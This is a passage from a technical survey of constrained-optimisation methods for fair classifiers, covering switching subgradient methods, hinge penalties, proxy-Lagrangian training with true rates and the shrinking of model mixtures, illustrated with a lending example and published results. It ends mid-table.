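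Plain ascent and the controller both reduced it to about 1.7 points, but the controller got there faster and had higher training accuracy (92.4% versus 89%). The controller worked only with a heavily smoothed error signal, a running average that kept 99% of its old value. Without smoothing, the proportional term amplified the noise and the multipliers became unstable. Sohrabi and colleagues suspect that no method could get far below 1.7 points here, because the constraint gradients from different minibatches point in different directions.

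Plain ascent was thus already a strong baseline for fairness, and the ten groups do not overlap. The controller made a larger difference in an image classifier where several layers could each keep at most 30% of their connections. Plain ascent overshot this limit by 5 to 28 points across layers. With the controller, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. The same controller setting worked for every constraint, which matters if there are too many groups to tune separately.

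Later work uses other feedback rules. *SPPID* and *A Unified Control-Theoretic Framework for Saddle-Point Dynamics in Constrained Optimization* (2026) add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the violation is changing. This is risky with small groups, because the difference between two independent noisy measurements is noisier than either one. *Constrained Optimization From a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization* (2025) sets the multipliers with a technique from non-linear control.

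### Choosing the two step sizes

The ratio of the two step sizes determines whether training reaches low loss or low violation first. Take the lender with only the A limit, which requires reducing a gap of 0.4 to 0.1. The best policy moves every cell's rate by the same amount $s$, so the Lagrangian is $s^2+\lambda(0.3-2s)$. Starting from zero, with a model step of 0.1 on $s$ and simultaneous updates, three choices of $\beta$ give these results:

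| Multiplier step $\beta$ | Gap after 11 steps | Loss after 11 steps | Gap after 100 steps | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.38 | 0.0001 | 0.21 | 0.0090 |
| 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.0021 | 0.10 | 0.0225 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.0503 | 0.10 | 0.0225 |

With the smallest step size, the multiplier rises so slowly that the lender's policy still has twice the permitted gap after 100 steps. Its loss is below the optimum of 0.0225 only because the policy exceeds the limit. With the largest step size, the gap reverses direction and the loss rises to more than twice the optimum before both settle, and at $\beta=0.5$ they would never settle.

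A developer who stops training early is therefore choosing a point on this path and should compare models on both loss and constraint violation. Kliachkin and colleagues found SSL-ALM less sensitive to its settings than a fixed penalty.

One step size $\beta$ rarely suits groups of very different sizes, because noise creates a false multiplier roughly proportional to $\beta$ divided by the group's share of the data. Making $\beta$ proportional to that share would equalise this error, but the multiplier for a group with 0.1% of the data would then adapt 500 times more slowly than that for a group with half of it. Sampling enough people from each small group avoids both problems with a single step size.

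## Switching subgradient methods

A switching subgradient method uses a rule to decide at each step whether to lower the loss or a violation. It has no multipliers, so it needs neither a step size for them nor a cap on their total. Huang and Lin credit the rule to a 1967 paper by Boris Polyak, while *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* (Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi, 2025) credits Naum Shor.

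### Polyak's rule

The rule handles a single constraint, so we first merge all $m$ constraints into their maximum:

$$c(\theta) = \max_{j=1,\dots,m} c_j(\theta).$$

This is zero or less exactly when every limit holds. The inputs are a starting model $\theta_1$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $T$. Step $t$ goes as follows:

1. Compute the violations $c_j(\theta_t)$ and find the largest.
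2. If the largest is at most $\varepsilon$, add $\theta_t$ to a set $\mathcal A$ of nearly feasible models and let $g_t$ be a subgradient of the loss.
3. Otherwise, let $g_t$ be a subgradient of the most violated constraint.
4. Set $\theta_{t+1} = \Pi_\Theta(\theta_t - \alpha g_t)$.

The output is the average of the models in $\mathcal A$. The program can keep a running sum, so it never stores more than about two copies of the model.

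### Why infeasible steps cannot go on for ever

Suppose the loss and the constraints are convex. Let $\theta^*$ be the best feasible model, $D$ its distance from the starting model, and $M$ an upper bound on the length of every subgradient. Set the step size to $\alpha = \varepsilon/M^2$. As in the primal-dual analysis, projection never increases the distance to $\theta^*$, so

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2 \le \|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2 - 2\alpha\, g_t^\top(\theta_t-\theta^*) + \alpha^2M^2.$$

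If step $t$ is on constraint $j$, the current model violates that constraint by more than $\varepsilon$, and $\theta^*$ does not violate it at all. By convexity,

$$g_t^\top(\theta_t-\theta^*) \ge c_j(\theta_t)-c_j(\theta^*) > \varepsilon.$$

Each infeasible step therefore reduces the squared distance to the solution by more than $2\alpha\varepsilon-\alpha^2M^2 = \varepsilon^2/M^2$, even though the solution is unknown. The squared distance starts at $D^2$ and cannot become negative, so the method reaches a nearly feasible model within $D^2M^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps.

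For a step on the loss, convexity gives $g_t^\top(\theta_t-\theta^*) \ge F(\theta_t)-F^*$. If the loss is more than $\varepsilon$ above the optimum, this step also reduces the squared distance by more than $\varepsilon^2/M^2$. Every step is therefore guaranteed to make this much progress unless it starts from a model already within $\varepsilon$ on both loss and violation.

The same sum also bounds the loss of the averaged model. Suppose that after $T = D^2M^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps the models in $\mathcal A$ had an average loss more than $\varepsilon$ above $F^*$. Adding up the inequality over all $T$ steps would put the final squared distance below $D^2 - T\varepsilon^2/M^2 = 0$, which is impossible. By convexity, the averaged model's loss is no higher than the average loss, so it is at most $F^*+\varepsilon$, and its violations are at most $\varepsilon$ because this holds for every model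 in $\mathcal A$. Upadhyay and colleagues prove the same guarantee with the constants rearranged, so that for a given $T$ the accuracy is $DM/\sqrt T$ and the step size is $D/(M\sqrt T)$.

This bound does not depend on the number of constraints, so it gives the same number of steps for 8 limits as for 236,192 if $D$ and $M$ are the same, though checking the larger set takes far more work. The proof uses neither strong duality nor Slater's condition, so it covers the earlier problem of minimising $w$ subject to $w^2 \le 0$, where no finite multiplier solves the dual.

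The proof also holds if step 3 uses any constraint violated by more than $\varepsilon$, not just the most violated one, so the search can stop at the first it finds. An auditor can therefore supply one violating group at a time without a list of all the groups. The search has to be complete only when it reports that no such group exists, because a missed group lets a violating model into the average.

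This argument can also be used to detect incompatible constraints. If $D^2M^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps produce no nearly feasible model, then no model within distance $D$ of the starting model satisfies all the constraints.

### The lender's first step

In the example of the lender with four cells, the A gap and the B gap each have a limit of 0.1. Both constraint gradients have length 1 and the loss gradient is shorter, so $M=1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the step size is also 0.01.

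At the lender's preferred rates, the A violation is 0.30 and the B violation is 0.20, so the first step is on the A limit. It lowers both rates for A=1 by 0.005 and raises both rates for A=2 by 0.005, so the four rates become 0.795, 0.595, 0.505 and 0.105. The A gap falls from 0.40 to 0.39. The squared distance to the solution falls by 0.0059, from 0.1300 to 0.1241, which is many times the guaranteed decrease of 0.0001.

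After about 50 steps, both violations are down to 0.01. Steps on the loss then push the gaps back up, and an occasional step on a constraint pushes one down again. The theorem requires 1,300 steps in total, after which the averaged policy exceeds each limit by about half a percentage point. This excess allows its loss, about 0.031, to be slightly below the constrained optimum of 0.0325.

### Switching as a dynamical system

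Progress is slow when steps partly undo each other. Gradient descent on a smooth convex loss without constraints needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps. Upadhyay and colleagues could prove only the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ for switching, even when the loss and the constraint are both smooth, and they argue that this is due to the method itself.

Their argument treats the model's path as a continuous flow, which is what the updates approach as the step size shrinks. The direction of this flow jumps wherever the violation crosses $\varepsilon$. Replacing the jump with a sigmoid gives

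$$\dot\theta = -\big[s\,\nabla c(\theta) + (1-s)\,\nabla F(\theta)\big], \qquad s = \sigma\big(\beta(c(\theta)-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a sharper switch. In ordinary gradient descent, the matrix of derivatives of the flow is symmetric, and the flow runs downhill without circling. Here the matrix has a skew-symmetric part unless the two gradients are parallel, so the flow can rotate, much like the spiralling pair of model and multiplier in the previous section. The rotation is strongest near the boundary and for sharp switches. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore propose "soft" switching, which blends the two gradients, and corrections borrowed from methods for min-max problems.

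### Constraints known only from samples

Polyak's rule needs the exact violation at every step. *Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints* (Lan and Zhou, 2016) presents cooperative stochastic approximation, which uses an estimate instead. At each step, the method estimates the constraint from $J$ random samples. If the estimate is within the tolerance, it takes a step along a noisy subgradient of the loss; otherwise, it uses one of the constraint. The output is again an average of the models whose estimates were within the tolerance.

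For convex problems, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, the same order as with exact constraint values. Testing the constraint at each step also takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so the total is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 10,000 steps with 10,000 samples each, ignoring constants. On the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps are enough if the constraint values are exact and the loss and the constraint are both strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at some minimum rate everywhere. Adding a small quadratic penalty on the parameters makes a convex loss strongly convex, but a covariance limit is linear, so it is never strongly convex.

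Basu and Nandy (2019), in *Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple Expectation Constraints*, extend the method to several constraints. At each step, the method estimates every constraint. If any exceed their tolerances, it picks one of them at random and takes a step to reduce it. After $N$ steps, the bounds on the excess loss and on every constraint's violation are of order $1/\sqrt N$, provided the sample size for each constraint grows in proportion to $N$.

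Basu and Nandy also identify gaps in the earlier convergence proof. Lan and Zhou treat which steps pass and which fail as independent of the sequence of models, but each decision depends on a model that earlier noisy decisions produced. The replacement proof also has a gap, because it assumes that no model along the way has a lower loss than the best feasible one. Nearly feasible models often do, as the lender's example shows.

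*Unified High-Probability Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Estimation* instead bounds the estimation error at all steps at once. Suppose that, with high probability, the estimated constraint value is never off by more than $\mathcal E$. With a suitable switching threshold $\varepsilon$, the averaged model's loss is then at most $\varepsilon$ above the optimum, and its violation is at most $\varepsilon+\mathcal E$. Since $\varepsilon$ must itself include $\mathcal E$, the estimation error counts twice in the violation bound.

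The total of roughly $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples mentioned earlier for variance-reduced running estimates comes from this result. The corresponding total for Lan and Zhou's method is roughly $\varepsilon^{-4}$. This comparison covers only switching methods with one convex constraint, not primal-dual methods.

One route to the faster rate assumes that when two models are close, the noise in the difference between their constraint values is small. A group's average loss usually satisfies this assumption, but a true acceptance rate does not, because it changes in jumps. The theorem could be extended to many groups by tracking each group's constraint separately, since if every estimate is within $\mathcal E$ of its true value, the largest estimate is within $\mathcal E$ of the largest true value.

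### How noise misleads the feasibility test

Suppose the method estimates a group's acceptance rate from 100 of its members. If the rate is near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. With a tolerance of 1 point, a model exactly at the limit fails the test 42% of the time, and a model 5 points over the limit passes 21% of the time.

A false failure leads to an unnecessary step on the constraint and makes the model more conservative than necessary. A false pass does more damage because the method then reduces the loss instead of the violation and adds the violating model to the average. Models are more likely to pass when their violation is underestimated by chance, so the measured violations of the models in $\mathcal A$ make the final model look fairer than it is.

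Taking the maximum over many groups adds a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose 1,000 separate groups are each exactly at their limit, with 100 sampled members per group. The largest true violation is zero, but the largest measured violation averages about 16 points, because the maximum selects the group with the unluckiest sample. Even if every group had 5 points of slack, the largest measured violation would still average about 11 points. The model would fail practically every test, and the method would keep correcting groups that need no correction without ever lowering the loss.

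Overlap reduces this bias somewhat, because groups that share members also share sampling errors. Small groups increase it, because their estimates are the noisiest and they are the most likely to be selected. Measuring the selected group again on a fresh sample before taking the step gives an estimate without selection bias, although that group may not be the one with the worst true violation.

Larger samples also help, but few intersections of groups have enough members. Measuring one rate near 50% to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 members of the group. Doing so for 1,000 groups at once takes about 41,000 members of each. A lender that cares only about the rates in its training data can compute them exactly by running the model on everyone in that data. The test is then reliable for those people but not for new applicants.

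### Merging by maximum or by average

The main alternative to the maximum is the average positive violation,

$$\bar c(\theta) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \max\big(c_j(\theta),0\big).$$

The average positive violation is easier to estimate than the maximum, because a small random sample of constraints gives a rough idea of the average but little information about the maximum. The average is also less sensitive to noise. In the example with 1,000 groups at their limits, the measured average would be about 2 points, compared with 16 for the maximum, and adding more groups of the same size would not increase it.

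However, the average protects individual groups poorly. To guarantee that no group exceeds its limit by more than $\varepsilon$, the average has to be at most $\varepsilon/m$. With this tolerance, the number of steps in the convex theorem grows by a factor of $m^2$, which is a million for 1,000 groups. Using the maximum instead gives the same guarantee without this factor.

Steps on the average and on the maximum also treat overlapping groups differently. If women, black people and black women all have approval rates that are too low, a step on the average raises a black woman's score for all three reasons at once. A step on the maximum raises it only for whichever of the three violations is largest at that step. But the average depends on how finely the groups divide the population. With ten binary attributes, only 20 of the 59,048 groups are single-attribute groups such as women, so a large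 violation for women as a whole adds little to the average unless it also appears in many of the intersections.

Basu and Nandy's random choice lies between the two. It spreads the steps over all the violated constraints, yet each step meets the condition in Polyak's proof, at least when the measurements are exact.

### When the loss and constraints are not convex

The proof for the convex case fails with sigmoid rates or a neural network. Huang and Lin extend the method to weakly convex functions, which become convex after adding a large enough quadratic term $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. A function is weakly convex if its curvature is nowhere below $-\rho$, and so is the maximum of several such functions. The gap between two groups' sigmoid rates is therefore weakly convex for a linear model.

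No efficient method can promise the best model for such problems in general, so the aim is a stationary point. But functions with kinks make even that too strict. The slope of $|w|$ is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so a model that stops at $w = 0.000001$ is no closer to having a zero slope than one at $w = 5$. Huang and Lin measure closeness to a stationary point instead. For a given model $\theta$, consider

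$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta'}\ F(\theta')+\frac{\hat\rho}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(\theta')+\frac{\hat\rho}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2\le 0,$$

where $\hat\rho$ is larger than $\rho$, so that this auxiliary problem is convex. If the best nearby model $\hat\theta$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta$, then $\theta$ is "nearly $\varepsilon$-stationary". The point $\hat\theta$ is feasible and satisfies the usual optimality conditions up to an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. The algorithm never has to compute it.

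A non-convex constraint also creates a new danger. The violation may have a local minimum above zero, and a method that only follows slopes could get stuck there. Huang and Lin rule this out near the feasible region with a uniform Slater condition. For every nearly feasible model $\theta$, there must be another model $\theta'$ such that

$$c(\theta')+\frac{\bar\rho}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 \le -s,$$

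with the same $s>0$ and $\bar\rho>\rho$ throughout. The ordinary Slater condition asks for one model with slack. The uniform version asks for a model with slack near every nearly feasible one, and the slack has to outweigh a charge for the distance. It follows that the constraint has a slope of at least some $\nu>0$ at the boundary, and that there are no traps within a distance of $\nu/\rho$ from the feasible region.

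The method then has to stay inside this safe zone. It starts from a feasible model and takes short steps of fixed size on the loss. On the constraint it uses Polyak's step size,

$$\alpha_t = \frac{c(\theta_t)}{\|g_t\|^2},$$

which is long when the violation is large and short when it is small. If the constraint is linear, one such step lands exactly on the boundary. In the lender's problem, a first step of 0.3 on the A limit and a second of 0.2 on the B limit lead straight to the optimal rates of 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.35. This happens only because the two gradients are perpendicular and the loss measures the distance from the starting rates.

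Huang and Lin prove that, after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps, a model drawn at random from the run is nearly stationary on average, to within a constant times $\varepsilon$. No model in the run has a violation above $\varepsilon^2$. The exponent is larger than in the convex case because $\varepsilon$ now measures a distance between models. As a function of the permitted violation $\varepsilon^2$, the number of steps grows at the same rate in both cases. Earlier methods with this complexity used two nested loops, and a developer had to decide how long to run the inner one.

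The method outputs one of the models from the run because averaging parameters makes little sense without convexity. When the constraints limit gaps in sigmoid rates, a linear model with all weights at zero is a feasible starting point.

### Two fairness experiments with two groups

Huang and Lin tested linear classifiers on three datasets, each divided into two groups.

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Groups |
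|---|---|---|---|
| a9a (a version of Adult) | 48,842 | Income | Men and women |
| bank | 41,188 | Subscription to a bank product | Aged 25–60 and all others |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffending | White and non-white |

One experiment reverses the usual roles of loss and fairness by minimising unfairness while keeping the training loss within 0.1% of its minimum. Unfairness is the largest gap between the two groups' sigmoid rates over 400 score thresholds. The constraint is convex and the objective is weakly convex. On all three datasets, switching with shrinking steps reduced both the unfairness and the distance to a stationary point faster than two double-loop methods, while keeping the constraint nearly satisfied. With a constant step size, switching was not always better.

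The other experiment is closer to the template used so far, since it minimises a classification loss plus a penalty that favours sparse models and puts the fairness limit in the constraint. The constraint limits the gap in sigmoid rates to 0.5 percentage points on a9a and 2 points on the other two datasets. Both the objective and the constraint are weakly convex, so the method uses Polyak's step on the constraint. Huang and Lin prove that this problem satisfies their uniform Slater condition.

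Neither experiment tests many overlapping groups. The second has two groups and one threshold, which gives a single fairness constraint, so the method never selects among several violated constraints. The first takes a maximum over 400 gaps, but they all compare the same two groups. The proof of the uniform Slater condition also covers only one pair of groups, and adding constraints can only make the condition harder to meet. The first experiment measures the progress of the optimisation, not how the classifiers treat new people. Kliachkin and colleagues later included a switching method in their benchmark of neural networks.

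### Hinge penalties

A close relative of switching adds the violation to the loss and minimises

$$F(\theta)+\rho\max\big(c(\theta)-\varepsilon,\,0\big).$$

The gradient is the loss gradient $\nabla F$ when the model is nearly feasible and $\nabla F+\rho\nabla c$ otherwise. For large $\rho$, the second term of this sum dominates, and Upadhyay and colleagues point out that gradient descent on this function then approximates the switching method.

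Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints*, apply a hinge penalty to the average positive violation, with a weight $\beta$ and no tolerance:

$$F(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m\max\big(c_j(\theta),0\big).$$

The hinge penalty's kink at zero lets a finite $\beta$ enforce the constraints exactly. Suppose the task is to minimise $-w$ subject to $w\le0$. For any $\beta$ above 1, the objective with the hinge penalty has its minimum at $w=0$, unlike the objective with the squared penalty in the earlier example.

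The algorithm samples a few constraints at each step and updates a running estimate of each sampled constraint's value. When the loss and the constraints are known only from samples, it takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ steps to reach a nearly stationary point, compared with $\varepsilon^{-8}$ for Huang and Lin's stochastic version.

These exponents don't account for the number of constraints, $m$. The bound on the number of steps is proportional to $\beta^6m$, and $\beta$ must exceed roughly the largest slope of the loss divided by $\delta$, where $\delta$ is a lower bound on the length of the penalty's gradient, before multiplying by $\beta$, at any model that violates a constraint. The paper gives a sufficient condition under which $\delta$ is proportional to $1/m$. In that case, $\beta$ grows in proportion to $m$ and the bound in proportion to $m^7$, so going from 10 constraints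 to 1,000 would multiply the bound by $10^{14}$.

The sufficient condition also requires the gradients of all the constraints to be linearly independent at any violating model. Overlapping groups can easily violate this condition. If every group has the same tolerance around the overall rate, the constraint for women is a weighted average of the constraints for the cells of women. Its gradient is the same weighted average of their gradients, so the gradients are linearly dependent. The underlying requirement on $\delta$ may still hold, but it can also fail when groups conflict, because their gradients can cancel.

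In practice, much smaller penalties worked. Yang and colleagues trained neural networks on Adult, COMPAS and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, with limits on the gaps in true and false positive rates at seven score thresholds. On Adult, a hinge penalty with $\beta=20$ satisfied all the limits, while a squared penalty needed a weight of 800. With the values measured in that run, the sufficient condition would have required a $\beta$ more than 100,000 times the largest slope of the loss. When both penalties satisfied the constraints about equally well, the hinge penalty ranked people more accurately. This test has more constraints than Huang and Lin's second experiment, but all of them again compare two groups.

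### Working without multipliers

Switching does not require guessing the cap $R$ of a primal-dual method or the weight $\beta$ of a hinge penalty, and $\varepsilon$ directly bounds the violation of every model that passes an exact test. It also keeps no running total of past violations that could push the model too far after it becomes feasible. The method still needs tuning because $D$ and $M$ are rarely known. Huang and Lin tried 16 combinations of tolerance and step size for each version of the method in their experiment with reversed roles.

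The method does not report how strongly each limit affects the loss, but the step counts give a rough estimate. In the lender's run, once both violations had fallen to 0.01, the method took about 15 steps on the A limit and 10 on the B limit for every 100 steps on the loss. These ratios match the optimal multipliers, 0.15 and 0.10. The rates can settle only if the steps cancel out on average, and the same balance of gradients defines the multipliers. Noise makes the counts less reliable, and for redundant groups they depend on how the method breaks ties. Without multipliers, the method also provides no dual value, so a lender cannot tell how far the model's loss is from the optimum unless it computes a lower bound separately.

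Switching methods also give cruder control over individual groups. Each switching step acts on only one constraint, whereas multipliers act on many at once and weight each separately. With a fixed step size, the step is no larger for a violation of 30 points than for one of 1.1. The method also selects the largest violation regardless of group size, so a 3-point violation for 0.1% of the population takes priority over a 2-point violation for half of it. A lender that disagrees with this ranking has to rescale the constraints or give each group its own tolerance, which brings back some of the hand-tuning that constraints were meant to avoid.

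## Training on rates that have no gradient

The primal-dual and switching methods both follow the constraints' gradients, but a true approval rate has zero gradient almost everywhere. Replacing every rate with a surrogate solves this, but training then enforces a limit on the surrogate instead of the rate. The proxy-Lagrangian method in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) uses the surrogates to update the model and the true rates to update the multipliers. It can use the true rates there because the multipliers' update requires only the value of each constraint, not its derivative, and we can get that value by counting approvals.

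### A surrogate that overstates the violation

Suppose five members of a group have scores of 1.0, 0.6, −0.2, −0.6 and −1.8. A lender approves anyone who scores above zero, so it rejects 60% of the group, but the limit is 40%. The lender can add $w$ points to every member's score, which adds $w^2/2$ to its loss. The surrogate counts each person with final score $z$ as $\max(0, 1-z)$ rejections, which is never less than the true count of 0 or 1.

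| Points added | Loss | True rejection rate | Surrogate rate | True violation | Surrogate violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 120% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.24 | 0.029 | 40% | 101% | 0 | 0.61 |
| 1.20 | 0.72 | 20% | 40% | −0.20 | 0 |

If the multiplier responds to the surrogate violation, it keeps rising until it reaches 2 and the lender adds 1.2 points. The lender then rejects only one person. Adding just over 0.2 points would have met the limit with a loss of about 0.02, so the lender's loss is about 36 times as large as necessary. If the multiplier responds to the true violation, with a step size of 0.5, it rises by 0.1 three times and stops at 0.3. The model's best reply is then to add 0.24 points, slightly more than it takes to approve the third person.

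The game is no longer zero-sum. At 0.24 points, raising the multiplier by another 0.1 would add 0.061 to the model player's objective but nothing to the multiplier player's. In an ordinary Lagrangian, these two amounts are always equal.

### Two objectives and two kinds of regret

For $m$ constraints $c_j$ with surrogates $\tilde c_j \ge c_j$, the model player minimises $L_\theta$ and the multiplier player maximises $L_\lambda$:

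$$L_\theta = \lambda_0F(\theta)+\sum_{j=1}^m\lambda_j\tilde c_j(\theta), \qquad L_\lambda = \sum_{j=1}^m\lambda_jc_j(\theta).$$

The weights $\lambda_0,\dots,\lambda_m$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Dividing $L_\theta$ by $\lambda_0$ gives an ordinary Lagrangian with multipliers $\lambda_j/\lambda_0$. Weight on the loss adds nothing to the multiplier player's objective, so $\lambda_0$ tends to be large only in rounds where the model nearly satisfies its limits.

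Finding a Nash equilibrium of a non-zero-sum game is computationally hard in general, so Cotter and his co-authors use a weaker equilibrium, which they define in terms of regret. External regret, used earlier to analyze the reduction, compares a player's results with those of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Swap regret compares them with the results of the best rule for replacing one option with another, such as "move all the weight on the loss to the constraint for women". The weaker equilibrium requires low external regret for the model player and low swap regret for the multiplier player.

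The reason lies in the output, a mixture that draws the model from round $t$ with probability proportional to that round's $\lambda_0$. Suppose the multiplier player had moved all its weight on the loss to constraint $j$. Its average gain would have been the left side of

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\lambda_{t,0}\,c_j(\theta_t)\le\epsilon_\lambda,$$

where $\epsilon_\lambda$ is its swap regret. Dividing both sides by the average weight on the loss, $\bar\lambda_0$, turns the left side into the mixture's expected violation of constraint $j$. Every true violation is therefore at most $\epsilon_\lambda/\bar\lambda_0$ in expectation. Low external regret does not imply this, because it only rules out gains from moving all the weight, in every round, to one constraint.

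The updates are

$$\theta\leftarrow\Pi_\Theta(\theta-\alpha g), \qquad M_{ij}\leftarrow\frac{M_{ij}\,e^{\beta v_i\lambda_j}}{\sum_kM_{kj}\,e^{\beta v_k\lambda_j}}.$$

Here $g$ is a minibatch subgradient of $L_\theta$, and $v$ contains a zero for the loss followed by the estimated true violations. Column $j$ of the matrix $M$ specifies how to redistribute the weight on option $j$. The next weights $\lambda$ solve $M\lambda=\lambda$, so redistributing them all this way leaves them unchanged.

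### What the theorem guarantees

The mixture's expected loss is at most $(\epsilon_\theta+\epsilon_\lambda)/\bar\lambda_0$ above that of the best model that satisfies the surrogate constraints, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model player's regret. In the example, that model has a loss of 0.72, so the theorem's upper bound is slightly above 0.72, even though the method reached 0.029. The guarantee for the loss is no better than that of using surrogates throughout.

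For neural networks, the theorem assumes an oracle that finds, for any weights, a model whose $L_\theta$ is within $\rho$ of the minimum. Then $\epsilon_\theta=\rho$, regardless of the number of rounds. Stochastic gradient descent on a network is not such an oracle. If the loss and surrogates are convex, ordinary subgradient steps can replace the oracle, even though the true rates are not convex.

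With hinge surrogates for demographic parity, there may be no feasible model to compare against. The surrogate for a group's rate minus the overall rate overstates the first with $\max(0,1+z)$ and understates the second with $\min(1,z)$, and these differ by at least 1 for any score $z$. The average of the surrogate gaps for men and women, weighted by group size, is therefore at least 1, so no model can satisfy a surrogate tolerance of 5 points for both. The theorem then gives no guarantee about the loss, and its lower bound on $\bar\lambda_0$ does not apply because it requires a model with slack in every surrogate constraint. Capping both functions between 0 and 1 makes the surrogate constraints feasible again, but they are no longer convex.

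The number of constraints matters more here than in the reduction. The bound on $\epsilon_\lambda$ is proportional to $\sqrt{(m+1)\ln(m+1)/T}$, so going from 8 constraints to 8,000 multiplies the required rounds by about 3,600, compared with about 4 for the reduction. The matrix $M$ has $(m+1)^2$ entries, or 56 billion for equalized odds over ten binary attributes. The simpler update from the example, which adds each true violation to its multiplier, avoids the matrix but has no such bound.

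### Shrinking the mixture

If the limit in the five-person example were 50%, no single model could meet it exactly, because the true rate changes in steps of 20 percentage points. Training would alternate between rejection rates of 60% and 40%, as in the earlier example with two classifiers, so the method returns a mixture of models.

A run of $T$ rounds can produce a mixture of $T$ models, which is impractical for large networks. A linear program can shrink it. We measure each model's loss $F_t$ and its violations $c_{j,t}$, then choose new probabilities $p_t$:

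$$\min_p\sum_tp_tF_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_tp_tc_{j,t}\le\epsilon \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_tp_t=1, \qquad p_t\ge0.$$

Some optimal solution is a vertex of the feasible region. With $T$ unknowns, a vertex satisfies at least $T$ of these conditions with equality. One is that the probabilities sum to one. If $k$ of the others are fairness limits, at least $T-k-1$ of the probabilities are zero, so the new mixture uses at most $k+1$ models, and never more than $m+1$. If $\epsilon$ is at least the original mixture's largest violation, the original mixture is also feasible, so the new one has no higher loss on the training data.

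The bound of $m+1$ models isn't very useful with thousands of constraints, especially if the lender saves only 100 models. But many constraints are redundant because the groups overlap, and we only need to count the independent ones in the vertex argument. For equalized odds over ten binary attributes, every group's rates are weighted averages of 2,048 numbers, one for each combination of full intersection and true label. So a mixture never needs more than 2,049 models, compared with the 236,193 that $m+1$ allows.

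Mixtures are often much smaller in practice. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta obtained mixtures of 3 to 5 classifiers in tests with 24 constraints, and of 4 to 8 regression models in tests with 20.

### Making the classifier deterministic

The standard way to remove the randomness is to approve everyone whose chance of approval is above 50%. This can change group rates drastically. If every member of a group has a 51% chance, the group's approval rate rises from about 51% to 100%.

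Hashing preserves the rates better. A hash function turns each record into a fixed number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the lender approves the applicant if this number is no higher than their chance of approval. An applicant who reapplies with the same record gets the same answer, and the lender doesn't have to store past draws. But the actual approval rates of small groups still miss the expected rates by as much as before, and hashing makes that error permanent.

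The guarantee also weakens as the number of rates grows. For 1,000 groups of 10,000 people with 50% chances, the theorem of Cotter and colleagues allows an error of up to 71 percentage points at 95% confidence, because it assumes only that the hash values of any two records are independent. With a fully independent draw for each person, a standard concentration bound limits the error to 2.3 points.

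Hashing can also give nearly identical people different decisions. Wu and colleagues prove that it is almost as bad in this respect as deciding by coin toss. If everyone's chance of approval is close to 50%, any two applicants get different answers about half the time. Drawing one threshold for the whole population treats similar people as similarly as the mixture did, but the lender may then approve nearly everyone or nearly no one. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues use a hash function that usually gives similar records the same threshold, which requires the lender to define similarity.

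Another option, variable binning, sorts people into clusters and divides each cluster among the classifiers in proportion to their probabilities. Cotter and colleagues tested it on six datasets with one protected group each. On the law school test data, thresholding changed the fairness measure by 11 points, hashing by 3 and binning by 2. In the regression tests, where the tolerance was 1 point, binning changed the measure by up to 18 points and hashing by up to 7.

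When the loss and surrogates are convex, the switching method can avoid a mixture. The lender tests the true rates and, whenever one violates its constraint by more than $\varepsilon$, takes a subgradient step on that constraint's surrogate. Polyak's proof still works because the surrogate violation is then also above $\varepsilon$. At least one model that passes the test has a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss among models that satisfy the surrogate constraints, provided such a model exists.

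### Experiments with true rates

The clearest evidence of over-correction comes from the Adult data. Cotter and colleagues trained linear models with one constraint each for women, men, black people and white people. Among people who earn over $50,000, each group's rate of positive predictions had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives the ratio of each group's rate to the overall rate on test data.

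| Training | Classifiers | Error | Women | Men | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Surrogates throughout, full mixture | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 97.5% | 126% | 99.8% |
| Surrogates throughout, shrunk | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, full mixture | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |
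| Proxy-Lagrangian, shrunk | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

Using surrogates throughout pushed the rate for black people far above the overall rate and raised the error. The shrunk proxy mixture had the same error as the unconstrained model and met every limit on the training data, but narrowly violated two on the test data. The constrained groups overlap, since everyone has both a sex and a race, but no limit applies to an intersection such as black women.

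Cotter and colleagues compare mixtures with single models in their longer paper. The "best" model is the saved model that ranks well on both training loss and worst violation. The next table gives the error in per cent, then the largest violation in percentage points, for the same four groups. The model is a small neural network for COMPAS and a linear model for Adult.

| Method | COMPAS, training | COMPAS, test | Adult, training | Adult, test |
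|---|---|---|---|---|
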